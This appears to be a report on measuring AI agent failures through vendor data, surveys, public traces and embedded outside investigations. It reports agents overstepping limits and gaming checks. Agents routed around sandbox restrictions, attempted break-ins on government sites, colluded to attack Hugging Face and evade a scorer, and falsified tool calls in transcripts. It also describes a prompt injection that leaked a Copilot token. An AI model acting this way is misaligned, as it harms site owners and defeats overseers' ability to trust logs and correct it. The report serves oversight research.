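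CrowdStrike has also worded the figure in ways that mean different things. In its report, agent-triggered leads are "tracking at 2.5x the rate" of human-triggered ones. The company wrote in its press release that they grew at 2.5 times the rate, and on its blog that agents produce 2.5 times more leads than manual activity. If agent leads doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 while human leads rose 40%, from 100,000 to 140,000, agent leads would have grown 2.5 times as fast but would make up only 1.4% of all leads.

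Even if agents do trigger 2.5 times as many leads as people, the comparison needs to account for how much each group does. An agent can run dozens of commands while a person reads an email. If agents ran ten times as many commands as people on these machines, they would trigger a quarter as many leads per command.

News coverage dropped most of these distinctions. Expert Insights' *AI Agents Now Trigger Risky Endpoint Behavior* (2026) described the leads as "risky behavior" and called agents the leading source of it on corporate machines. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) cited the same number as evidence of AI's growing role in threat hunting, which is defenders' work. Expert Insights also dated the figure to the first quarter of 2026, not the full year, which may well be right, since CrowdStrike notes on its website that its statistics may come from shorter periods within the year.

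### Sophos's week of alarms

Sophos was more careful, describing its analysis as a "first-pass, short signal dump" and most of the activity as benign. Its 56.2% figure is a share of alarms, so it doesn't show how many agents touched stored passwords. That would require knowing how many machines ran agents and how many of those set off no alarm. The Hacker News' *AI Coding Agents Found Triggering Endpoint Security Rules Built to Catch Attackers* rightly warned that the data was "not an industry census".

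The individual cases are more informative than the percentages. Claude Code, using a popular add-on for controlling a web browser, decrypted the browser's stored credentials. Sophos thought this was almost certainly harmless, because the agent was automating a browser session, but its rule is meant to block exactly that action. In another case, OpenAI's Codex tried to download Python from the official website with a Windows tool that attackers often misuse, and Sophos's software blocked the download. Codex tried several variations over the next ten minutes and then switched to a second tool, which the software also blocked.

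Sophos notes that this kind of switching used to distinguish a live attacker from a simple script. The download was legitimate, which is a good outcome for a security vendor but a less clear one for somebody overseeing agents. Codex met a barrier and looked for a way around it, much as the models in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own reports did. Whether it should have stopped to ask depends on its instructions, which Sophos's telemetry doesn't contain. Security rules test whether an action resembles an attack, not whether anyone authorized it, so the mail agent that changes the wrong customer's address would probably not trigger any.

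Security companies also change their detection rules. Sophos adjusted one that was written more than five years ago to catch disguised commands, because agents write commands in a similar style. Such a change can reduce the number of alarms even if agents behave the same as before, so a vendor's trend line is hard to interpret unless the vendor lists its rule changes.

### Why a vendor might count high

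Security vendors sell protection against the threats they count. CrowdStrike's report ends with a long list of its products, including one for monitoring employees' AI use and agents. The vendors' samples consist of their own customers, who can afford protection and chose to buy it. Vendors also sell subscribers more detailed intelligence than the public gets. Publishing the raw data would let outsiders check the figures, but it would also give away what subscribers pay for.

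A security company can use either a sharp rise in attacks or a slowdown to support the same sales message, without falsifying any numbers. CrowdStrike reported that intrusions by human attackers and their automated tools rose about 4% in the latest year, compared with 27% the year before, even though it had widened its definition to include automated attacks. It wrote that the plateau didn't indicate any reduction in risk and that attackers were investing in more complex campaigns. That may be true, but a 27% rise would presumably have been bad news too, and it's hard to think of a result that would have led the company to tell customers they needed less protection.

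### How a few answers became billions of dollars

Researchers worried about security figures long before AI agents existed. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) examined how surveys estimate national losses from online crime. Florêncio and Herley worked at Microsoft, which also sells security products. The usual method is to ask a sample of people what they lost, take the average and multiply it by the population. If the sample is 1,000 people and the population is 200 million, each answer stands for 200,000 people. One respondent who claims to have lost $50,000 therefore adds $10 billion to the national total.

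Such errors don't cancel out, because reported losses can't fall below zero but can be exaggerated without limit. In 2006, the US Federal Trade Commission threw out two answers from its identity theft survey of about 5,000 people. Keeping them would have added $37.3 billion to the estimate, roughly tripling it.

This problem is worse for rare events, because most respondents have nothing to report. In one survey of 4,000 people that Florêncio and Herley examined, the figures on phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords) were based on about three victims. If 1% of people have suffered a crime and another 1% falsely say they have, up to half of the reported cases may be invented.

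This criticism applies only partly to the agent surveys. The 88% figure counts each organization once, so no single extreme answer could have produced it. The criticism would apply in full to a survey that estimated the money lost to agents. HiddenLayer's one-in-eight figure may rest on few cases. If 100 of its 250 respondents had each reported one breach, one in eight would be about 13 breaches.

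A bigger problem with the 88% figure is that organizations chose whether to answer. Florêncio and Herley show that if victims are more likely than others to respond, a survey overstates how common the problem is. Suppose that 60% of organizations had really had an agent incident and that they were five times as likely to respond as the rest. The survey would then get 300 responses from organizations with an incident for every 40 from those without, and would report 88%. Nobody has shown that this happened, but people who have had trouble with agents have an obvious reason to fill in a questionnaire about it.

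The definition is also loose. "Confirmed or suspected" counts a manager who wondered about an odd log entry the same as one who lost a customer database. Intelligibberish contrasts the 88% with the 82% of executives who were confident that their policies protect against unauthorized agent actions, and calls the gap perhaps the report's most dangerous finding. But if most of the incidents were minor or only suspected, many of those executives could be right.

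### What vendors leave out

Vendors can also mislead readers by choosing which attacks to report. In *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay collected 700 public reports on targeted digital attacks from 2009 to 2018, 629 from commercial vendors and 71 from independent research centers. They expected vendors to favor novel attacks by famous hackers on wealthy victims, because free reports advertise paid services, which activists, journalists and charities can rarely afford.

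Eighty-two of the commercial reports (13%) discussed an attack on civil society, and only 22 (4%) made one their main subject. Eight dealt with the targeted use of commercial spyware. By then, the university research group Citizen Lab had traced such spyware to dozens of countries.

These percentages alone don't prove bias, since nobody knows what share of all attacks hit civil society. The researchers acknowledge that independent centers are themselves biased toward civil society, and Deibert has co-written Citizen Lab reports. Their case study of APT28, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence, is more persuasive. Of 57 commercial reports on the group, only 15 mentioned civil society and two gave it priority. Yet vendors could see these attacks. When the vendor SecureWorks counted the targets of one APT28 campaign, 36% were activists, journalists and similar groups.

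No comparable study exists for AI agents. If the pattern holds, vendors will report on coding agents in large companies and on agents that do something dramatic, and much less on cases like a small charity whose agent sends its donor list to the wrong address. The people an agent affects are often not the vendor's customers.

### What vendors are good for

Maschmeyer still sees value in vendors' reports. In comments to Cybersecurity Dive, Maschmeyer called public reporting "a great and rich source of information on threats" but warned that a significant part of the picture is missing. In the same article, the industry replies that companies cover what they know best, and that publicly funded organizations should fill the gap if society wants more. That seems to me a fair defense of any one vendor, but it doesn't supply the missing information.

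Vendors can also do things that developers can't or don't. Sophos applied the same rules to agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor, whereas a developer normally has records only of its own. Kovrr tested a claim that GitHub's command-line coding agent would stop exporting telemetry rather than send it over an unencrypted connection. The agent sent 407 kilobytes anyway, including the contents of prompts, without warning. Kovrr also cites work by another vendor, Orca Security, showing that a hidden instruction in a GitHub post could lead GitHub's Copilot agent to leak an access token with full write access to the user's code.

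A vendor that gets such findings wrong will damage its reputation, because GitHub can object and rivals can repeat the test. Reputation is therefore a good safeguard for specific technical findings, but a much weaker one for a figure like CrowdStrike's 2.5, because no customer or competitor has the data to disprove it.

### Questions to ask about a vendor's figure

Some of these questions come from Kovrr's *The Three Questions Every AI Telemetry Claim Should Survive* (2026). They are good questions, even though the piece ends by inviting readers to book a demonstration of Kovrr's product.

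- What does one case consist of? It might be an alarm, a lead, a suspicion, an attempt or a confirmed harm, and the vendor should say how many cases a person checked.
- Out of how many? A count needs the number of agents, machines or tool calls behind it, and a comparison with humans needs the same number for them.
- Who wrote the record? Each of the five agents Kovrr tested takes its telemetry settings from the developer's own files or environment variables. If somebody switches the telemetry off, the result looks like a quiet week. A cloud provider's audit log is harder for the agent to influence.
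- Does the record show what the agent tried or what happened? In an agent's own telemetry, a command that deletes a company's data can look the same as a harmless one. Finding out what changed takes a second record, such as the database's log.
- Is the record complete? Google's Dapper, an ancestor of today's tracing tools, kept one trace in 1,024. That is plenty for finding a fault that keeps recurring and almost useless for finding a single unauthorized transfer.
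- If the figure comes from a survey, who answered, and how many of them had anything to report? For money lost, Florêncio and Herley would discard any estimate that comes without the median or another measure of how far a few large answers dominate.
- Did the vendor change its rules or definitions during the period?
- Whose agents, and whose losses, could never have shown up in this vendor's data?

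## What can be learned without access to the logs?

People without access to company records can still learn a good deal about what agents are equipped to do. In 2026 they also uncovered misconduct that the company responsible had not announced. But nobody has worked out from the outside how often agents fail.

### Counting the tools

An agent can send an email or move money only if somebody has given it a tool for doing so, and many of these tools are public. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) counts the tools published through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to tools. Stein works at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models.

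In this protocol, a server is a small program that offers agents one or more tools. Stein searched GitHub, where programmers share code, and Smithery, a registry of such servers, for servers published between November 2024, when the protocol came out, and February 2026. The search produced 73,338 candidates. Stein removed duplicates and unpopular entries, and Claude screened out documentation and unrelated code, which left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. Claude then sorted the tools into three groups. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyze or plan, and action tools change something outside the agent. Fourteen people with graduate degrees in machine learning each labeled 100 tools, and their labels matched Claude's 81% of the time.

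About 51% of the published tools are for reading, 13% for reasoning and 36% for taking action. But action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months. Software development and other IT work account for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Business management, finance and customer service come second, with 18% of the tools and 5% of server downloads.

Most action tools belong to occupations in which mistakes have moderate consequences, such as running computer systems. Finance is the main exception. The number of servers with tools for making payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. A financial regulator could use this data to decide which firms to ask how many payments agents made, which the server counts don't show. Stein's work was part of a trial with British financial authorities.

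Public tools can also give early warning of capabilities that AI companies later add to their own products. Someone published an unofficial server for Google Calendar in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added calendar tools to its products and eight months before OpenAI did.

### Why a download is not a use

Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to download figures. A download shows that somebody installed a server, perhaps to try it once. A programmer who reinstalls the same server on a new virtual machine every morning adds a download each day, while an office worker who switches on a ready-made connector in Claude's app adds none, however often the agent uses it. Stein warns that the data may mostly show which tools developers are trying out.

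Another weakness of the 65% figure is that it doesn't measure the share of agents' tool calls that change something. Download figures exist only for whole servers, so Stein counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server. Suppose a browser server has 18 tools that act, such as clicking and typing, and two that read. Somebody who installs it only to read web pages still adds 18 to the action count and two to the perception count. The action share can therefore rise because popular servers bundle more action tools, even if agents rarely use them. It's still plausible that agents are acting more, since people are increasingly installing servers that allow it.

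General-purpose tools make the problem worse because a browser tool can do almost anything a person can do on the web, whereas a tool for sending cryptocurrency has one obvious use. General-purpose servers grew from 41% to 50% of downloads. If the electricity supplier in the earlier example installed one, an outsider might learn that its mail agent could fill in the grid operator's form, but not whether the agent had done so for the right customer. Stein also expects the method to stop working if agents start building their own tools as they need them.

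Even the finding that software work dominates depends on the unit of measurement. Stein put the results of several studies into the same US occupational categories, which differ slightly from the task categories above. The table shows the share for computer and mathematical work, a field that employs 1.8% of the world's workers.

| Evidence | Unit | Computer and mathematical work |
|---|---|---|
| Public agent tools | Downloads | 92.0% |
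| Public agent tools | Tools published | 65.8% |
| OpenRouter | Tokens | 58.0% |
| Anthropic's API | Usage | 51.7% |
| Perplexity's browser agent | Queries | 30.4% |

The studies cover different months and customers, so some of the difference between their results reflects real differences in use. But downloads seem to overstate programmers' share. On Smithery, which also counts the use of servers that nobody has to download, IT tools had about 80% of uses, compared with 90% of downloads in Stein's main data.

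### What developers put in writing

Product documentation covers some things that a list of tools can't, such as whether an agent has an emergency stop and who has tested the agent. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer and colleagues screened 95 candidates, chose 30 agents and tried to fill in 45 fields about each from public sources, without testing the agents. They found no information for 17% of all fields, but for 56% of the safety fields (135 of 240). Only four of the 30 agents had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

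The other 26 may still have been tested. The Index covers the agent product and leaves out evaluations of the underlying model, so a developer that had tested its model thoroughly could have a blank entry. Others may have tested their agents and kept the results private. The researchers wrote "none found" in such cases and used "none" only when they had confirmed there were none. They also gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30.

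The missing agent evaluations still matter, because testing the model alone can't cover the tools and permissions that the product adds. A model that behaves well in conversation may behave differently once it has access to a browser and a user's passwords.

Documentation also describes only how the product is meant to work, and it can be wrong, as Kovrr found with GitHub's coding agent. The Index is therefore better evidence of what developers are willing to disclose than of how safe their agents are.

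### What the people who run agents report

Surveys can reach companies that publish neither tools nor documentation. *Measuring Agents in Production*, one of the larger attempts, surveyed 306 practitioners and conducted 20 in-depth interviews. According to Stein's summary, 86 of the 306 had agents in deployment. Of the 69 who answered about field of work, 48% named technology, 44% finance and banking, 42% corporate services and 17% legal compliance.

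Finance ranks almost as high as technology in the survey, although it accounts for only a small share of tool downloads. One likely reason is that banks build their tools privately, so a search of GitHub can't find them. The survey also counts a bank with one agent the same as a software company with thousands.

About 68% of the deployers in the survey restricted their agents, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervened. This figure relies on a few dozen people's descriptions of their own systems. In Anthropic's logs, coding agents sometimes took more than a hundred actions on one prompt. Both findings can be true, because a bank's customer service agent and a programmer's assistant do very different jobs, but neither should be generalized to all agents.

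Interviews are better for learning why companies make these choices. For *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report commissioned by the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups. In mid-2026 they found two main patterns of deployment. Companies gave employees fairly flexible agents for work that a person or a program could check. They gave customers much more limited agents, which sorted documents or answered questions from a handbook, because a public mistake would damage the company's reputation or break a regulator's rules. Hardly anyone was deliberately connecting agents across different parts of a business.

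Those motives would not have appeared in any log. But interviewees can report only the failures they have noticed, and they have reason to protect their employers. Consultations like this one also miss people who run agents at home. Reid and colleagues point out that these people don't need a risk department's approval.

### Signed code and donated transcripts

Coding agents often leave their names in public code. Stein searched the servers' GitHub repositories for these traces and counted a server as built with AI help if its repository had at least one. A trace could be a saved change that listed an agent as co-author or came from a known bot account, a settings file for a coding agent, or a mention of one by name. By this measure, the share of new servers built with AI help rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Claude Code accounted for 69% of the servers with such traces.

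Stein regards these figures as underestimates, because agents that leave no label go uncounted. The figures can also overstate agent use, because a settings file shows that a programmer had set up an agent, but the agent may have written very little. Claude Code's large share may also partly reflect which products label their work.

The bigger limitation for oversight is that a repository contains only what somebody chose to publish. It usually leaves out the user's instructions, the abandoned attempts and the commands the agent ran. If an agent deleted a customer database while fixing a bug, the repository might contain only the working fix.

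A transcript donated by a user can include all of this. It may be the best evidence available to outsiders of how a particular failure happened, since it shows both what the user asked for and what the agent did. It is poor evidence of how common the failure is, because donors choose what to share. They have good reason to share funny transcripts and withhold ones in which the agent exposed an employer's files.

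### What agents left on other people's websites

The most serious outside discoveries of 2026 came from sites that agents had used without the site owners' agreement. In early September, *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx et al., 2026) described about 18,000 posts by agents on the German coding wiki mentioned earlier. The agents were working on tasks that involved looking up information on the web, and they used the wiki to share answers and ways around the restrictions on their test environments. In their posts, they identified themselves as OpenAI agents.

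That is weak evidence by itself, since anyone can write anything on a wiki, but OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own. The researchers concluded that the agents were internal, not run by customers, and probably a different group from the one that attacked Hugging Face. Eight days later, Reuters reporters Satter and Seetharaman (2026) described more of the same activity in *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*. They considered it closer to spam than to hacking.

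Researchers at Transluce, which studies the behavior of AI models, and several other institutions then searched the records of urlquery.net, a public service for checking whether web addresses are safe. Agents had been using it to get around limits on their internet access. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) identifies about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents. The evidence of agent activity is fairly strong from March 6, 2026, about two months before the earliest activity then known, and weaker for a few bursts in November 2025.

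In three cases in May and June, agents that couldn't get data by ordinary means tried to break into the sites that held it. The targets were a university library, a public data service and an Australian government agency for health statistics. The agents' tasks had nothing to do with security, which shows that a harmless task doesn't rule out an attack. The agents linked to OpenAI were probably internal, so these cases don't refute Anthropic's view that break-ins are unlikely in ordinary use.

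Cable and colleagues linked two of the three cases to the agents on the wiki because the targets, methods and timing matched, but they could not link the third, which involved the university library. They saw no sign that the attacks had succeeded, but they could not be certain, because the service also allows private scans and the agents may have used other routes. On the day they published, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that OpenAI agents had infiltrated several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. The researchers think this probably overlaps with the case they had found. If so, the public records showed the attempt but not how far it went.

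*AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up based partly on a Portuguese web archive, found another two crude attacks that failed, one on a US Department of Education site and one on Canada's national library and archives. Agents had also used aggressive methods to collect data from many other American government sites, though the researchers found no case in which the agents obtained anything that wasn't already public.

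Outsiders can check much of this work because the researchers publicly released the urlquery.net data. But public records often don't show which model or operator was involved. In October, Transluce's *Incident Investigations* listed a possible case of agents searching newspaper archives, marked "Model and operator unknown." Another entry from the same day names the models, including Grok 4.5, because the activity came from public benchmark runs.

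These discoveries also depended on agents using services that happen to publish their records, such as wikis. An agent that misuses a company's internal mail system leaves no public record. That may be why the method has mostly found agents doing web research and provides little information about agents working for customers.

### When agents reach a real organization

A website's owner has records that the public doesn't. In October 2026, agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI, and impersonated staff. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events during an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended, and names Trajectory Labs as the outside company involved.

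According to Epoch AI, the agents accessed no private data. A site's owner can check its own systems to confirm this, while researchers working from public scans can only report that they saw no sign of a breach. But as in the Hugging Face case, the owner could not ordinarily tell from the site's log that the strange visitors were part of a test, or whose test it was.

The agents were in testing, so the case can't show how customers' agents behave. Epoch AI is also an unusual victim, because its staff know what AI agents are and have a professional interest in publishing what they find. A small shop might mistake the same visits for an ordinary attack, or not notice them.

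Sometimes only the organization running a test notices that agents have misbehaved. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine cybersecurity test in which agents took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. The institute had given the agents access to the open internet and switched off some of their safety filters. It discovered what the agents had done and disclosed it.

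### Why incident databases miss most failures

Several databases collect published cases of harm from AI. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that these sources are not enough to understand agents. Incident reporting relies largely on public information, which leaves out records such as the agent's reasoning and browser history. A news story may show that an agent bought something without permission, but it often can't show whether the agent misunderstood its user or followed instructions hidden in a web page. These two problems would need different fixes.

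Incident databases can at least sort their cases reliably. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes how the project checked its AI models' classifications against those of human experts. The experts first classified incidents independently, which showed how often people agree with one another, and then settled their differences. Where a model did much worse than that human baseline, the team revised the model's instructions until it matched the baseline. A model tuned this way may do somewhat less well on new cases. The check still makes the categories more trustworthy, though it can't add incidents that nobody reported.

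A failure gets into a database built from news only if somebody notices it, realizes that an agent was responsible and tells the public. The two patterns that Reid and colleagues found suggest that many failures will never reach such a database. A colleague may correct a mistake by an employee's agent before anybody outside hears about it, and a company may keep quiet about a mistake by a customer's agent to protect its reputation.

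Failures that involve several agents are even harder to record. Reid and colleagues note that some have no single point of failure, because the harmful behavior arises only when the agents interact. If two companies' purchasing agents drive up a price by reacting to each other, each company could find that its agent had worked normally, and neither would have an incident to report. Reid and colleagues also write that even for single agents, researchers often don't agree on how to measure the frequency of failures.

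The gaps can distort comparisons as well as totals. Nobody has the real figures, but suppose that customer service agents and internal office agents each cause 1,000 failures a year. If one in 20 customer service failures reaches the news but only one in 1,000 office failures does, a database built from news reports would list 50 customer service failures and one office failure. A reader could easily conclude that customer service agents were 50 times as dangerous.

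Trends have the same weakness, because the count rises when more people look. Anyone who searched a news-based database in August 2026 would have found nothing about the agents on urlquery.net, although they had been active there for at least five months.

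## What happens when outside researchers are let in?

Traces on public websites can show that agents misbehaved, but they rarely include the agents' instructions or reasoning, which are in the developer's transcripts. In the summer of 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI let three outside researchers read about 1,300 of these transcripts. In November it agreed to host teams from four organizations. The three researchers learned things that nobody could have found in public records, but OpenAI decided what they saw and could remove material from what they published. None of this access has covered agents working for customers.

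### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on it in early July. Many of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) cites an estimate of 30–40%.

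Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they found a way to leave messages, and about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face to look for clues about how the benchmark's scoring program worked. They already had a way to produce the hidden text, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the text by the wrong route. They broke into Hugging Face's systems to get around this check, but as far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI had never set one up.

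Hugging Face's own logs could show the break-in but not why the agents took part. The transcripts showed that agents recognized the attack as outside their assigned task and joined anyway, partly because they were inclined to help the other agents. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, though OpenAI had switched off the model's cybersecurity filters for the test.

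### Six days on site

OpenAI agreed on terms with METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, on July 29. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood started work at OpenAI that evening. They had planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, and they spent six days there in all. They published their report on August 26.

OpenAI set the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13. It says it chose the start date because that was when a model first gained administrator access to the internal system that agents later used for their messages. The researchers' remit did not include checking whether that was the first time. The end date was easier to confirm, because Hugging Face also reports cutting off access on July 13.

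The two sides agreed on seven questions, covering the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether the benchmark had contributed to the misconduct. Six resemble questions that METR had proposed in July for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the one about the benchmark. It was worth asking, since the impossible tasks clearly did contribute, but it was also the question most likely to shift some of the blame from the model to the test.

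The agreement did not cover whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how their training had produced the behavior. It also did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, the extent of the security breach, or the quality of the company's own investigation. A regulator would probably want to know about those things first.

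The outside researchers couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so OpenAI's staff supplied the data they asked for. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the main message board. The entries far outnumber the messages because agents split each file they shared into hundreds or thousands of pieces. The outside researchers also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

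The outside researchers could not run the research model, so they couldn't change one detail of the situation and see whether it would still have joined the attack. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

METR took no payment, in line with its standard policy. It did accept free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth about $400,000.

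### Checking records that the company picked

When a company hands over a selection of its records, outsiders need a way to tell what is missing. OpenAI first gave the researchers about 285 transcripts, which its staff had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The researchers noted in a draft that their data was incomplete. On their last visit, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had interacted with the main board, including some they already had.

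To test whether this larger set was complete, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Many transcripts had small gaps, so they could read a bit over 90% of that activity. The method works because the board and the transcripts recorded the same events separately, so an agent missing from the transcripts would still have left its messages on the board. It can't detect agents that communicated only somewhere else. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the unauthorized messages sent through the same internal system. The researchers found this estimate plausible but didn't check it carefully.

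The extra visits also corrected mistakes. The word "PHASEONE" kept appearing in the agents' messages, and the researchers had assumed it was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was a name, usually for an agent that had given hundreds of assignments to others. If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, the researchers might well have published the mistake.

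At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified tool calls, showing one command when the agent had run another. All the cases the researchers found were small, obvious tests of the technique, and where agents explained why they wanted to alter transcripts, the aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not people. But the search missed some cases the researchers knew about, and more skillful falsification would be harder to spot. The researchers thought it unlikely that the message board had also been changed, but they couldn't rule it out, because OpenAI copied the board on July 20, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it.

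This matters beyond one incident because developers rely on transcripts when they search for misconduct. It is another reason to compare transcripts with a second record that the agent can't access.

### OpenAI's model did most of the reading

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Three people couldn't read 1,300 of them in six days, so they gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and checked what they could. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts.

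The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, and gave the change an innocent description. The analysis agent's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers had a second agent review the case, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because the attacker had got the other agents' approval on the message board.

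GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack. The researchers saw no specific sign that it had lied in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had. Using another developer's model would have reduced this conflict of interest, though OpenAI might not have wanted its transcripts sent to a competitor. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's computers could have avoided both problems, but its analysis might have been worse.

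Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but they say an investigation of this size would have been infeasible in the time they had without AI. Any outsider who gets access to a large developer's transcripts will have to choose between using AI and risking such errors, or doing a smaller or slower investigation.

### What only OpenAI has described

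In a talk at Black Hat, a security conference, OpenAI gave its own account of events outside the agreed dates. It described agents using unauthorized message boards during training since May, and agents breaking further into OpenAI's infrastructure after July 13. It also published a report on the incident that drew partly on the outside investigation.

Wijk and colleagues didn't see that report before it came out, and their terms did not include confirming its claims or those in the talk, so their work is not an audit of OpenAI's account. Outsiders found OpenAI agents posting on a German wiki from mid-May, which independently supports part of that account. The researchers had only the company's word for the damage to OpenAI's own systems.

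### How independent was the investigation?

The researchers could describe the broad scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Their private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model. It commented on the draft's structure, emphasis and tone, and the researchers made changes in response.

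The researchers state at the top of the report that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. This is useful because, if OpenAI had insisted on hiding something important, the researchers could have warned readers without revealing what it was.

Critics can still object that OpenAI chose the dates, supplied the data and the model that analyzed it, and had the power to redact. METR's work also depends on good relations with AI companies, and the researchers knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They write in a footnote that this affected their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. This influence is the hardest to correct for, because readers can't tell which sentences it softened. A policy against taking payment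 doesn't remove the pressure, because the assessor still needs companies to invite it back.

The researchers think the exercise sets "an excellent precedent". OpenAI brought them in during its own investigation, gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and supplied more data when they complained that some was missing. The published findings are also unflattering. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in.

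Both views are largely right, because they concern different things. The report is strong evidence of what the agents did and how they reasoned between July 7 and July 13, but it provides almost no evidence of whether OpenAI should have prevented the attack, because the agreed questions didn't cover that.

### The assessments announced in November

In September 2026, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* argued that the usual outside test, run on a nearly finished model shortly before release, couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, added that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use of it. Tests of the model alone can't reveal gaps in that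 coverage.

Some outside access had already gone further than pre-release tests. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies let METR test their most capable internal models, read the models' raw reasoning and learn how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote each company a private report, and each company approved the non-public information that METR could disclose.

An embedded assessor works inside the developer, with access to some of its internal records. Anthropic pledged to host such assessors with the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on September 12. Ten days later, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors, one of which gave it time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On November 16, OpenAI named four organizations in *Our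 first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on OpenAI's descriptions, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | What it is to assess | What OpenAI agreed to open |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions in training, tests or internal use, and whether safeguards would detect it | In the first stage, selected models and saved versions from training, training data, test results, monitoring systems and behavior they had flagged |
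| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that its own tests and monitors may have missed | Samples of saved versions, training and test transcripts, and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture behavior such as deception and manipulation | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, many past transcripts and safety documents |
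| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Models' internal workings, for analysis on Goodfire's own platform |

Apollo Research planned to send six people for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027. METR can set its own priorities and follow up what it finds rather than run a fixed list of tests, but only within the one training run and the access that OpenAI has agreed to. OpenAI and METR have also reached a preliminary agreement on a further assessment of OpenAI's monitors, for which METR published a proposal in October.

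### Who decides, and what the public gets to read

Transluce has published the terms of its work with OpenAI. Its staff can ask for more access during the work, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. OpenAI must also approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a place to work.

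If Transluce and OpenAI disagree, Transluce must first go to its contact at OpenAI. The disagreement can then go to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and if that isn't enough, Transluce can raise its concerns with the committee directly. The committee will also receive the complete, unredacted findings, so people other than OpenAI's managers can read what the managers removed. However, the committee is part of the foundation's board and doesn't answer to the public.

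Transluce has editorial control of its public report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce will disclose what access it requested, which requests OpenAI denied and how the denials affected its conclusions. It has agreed not to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though its access includes at least one of them.

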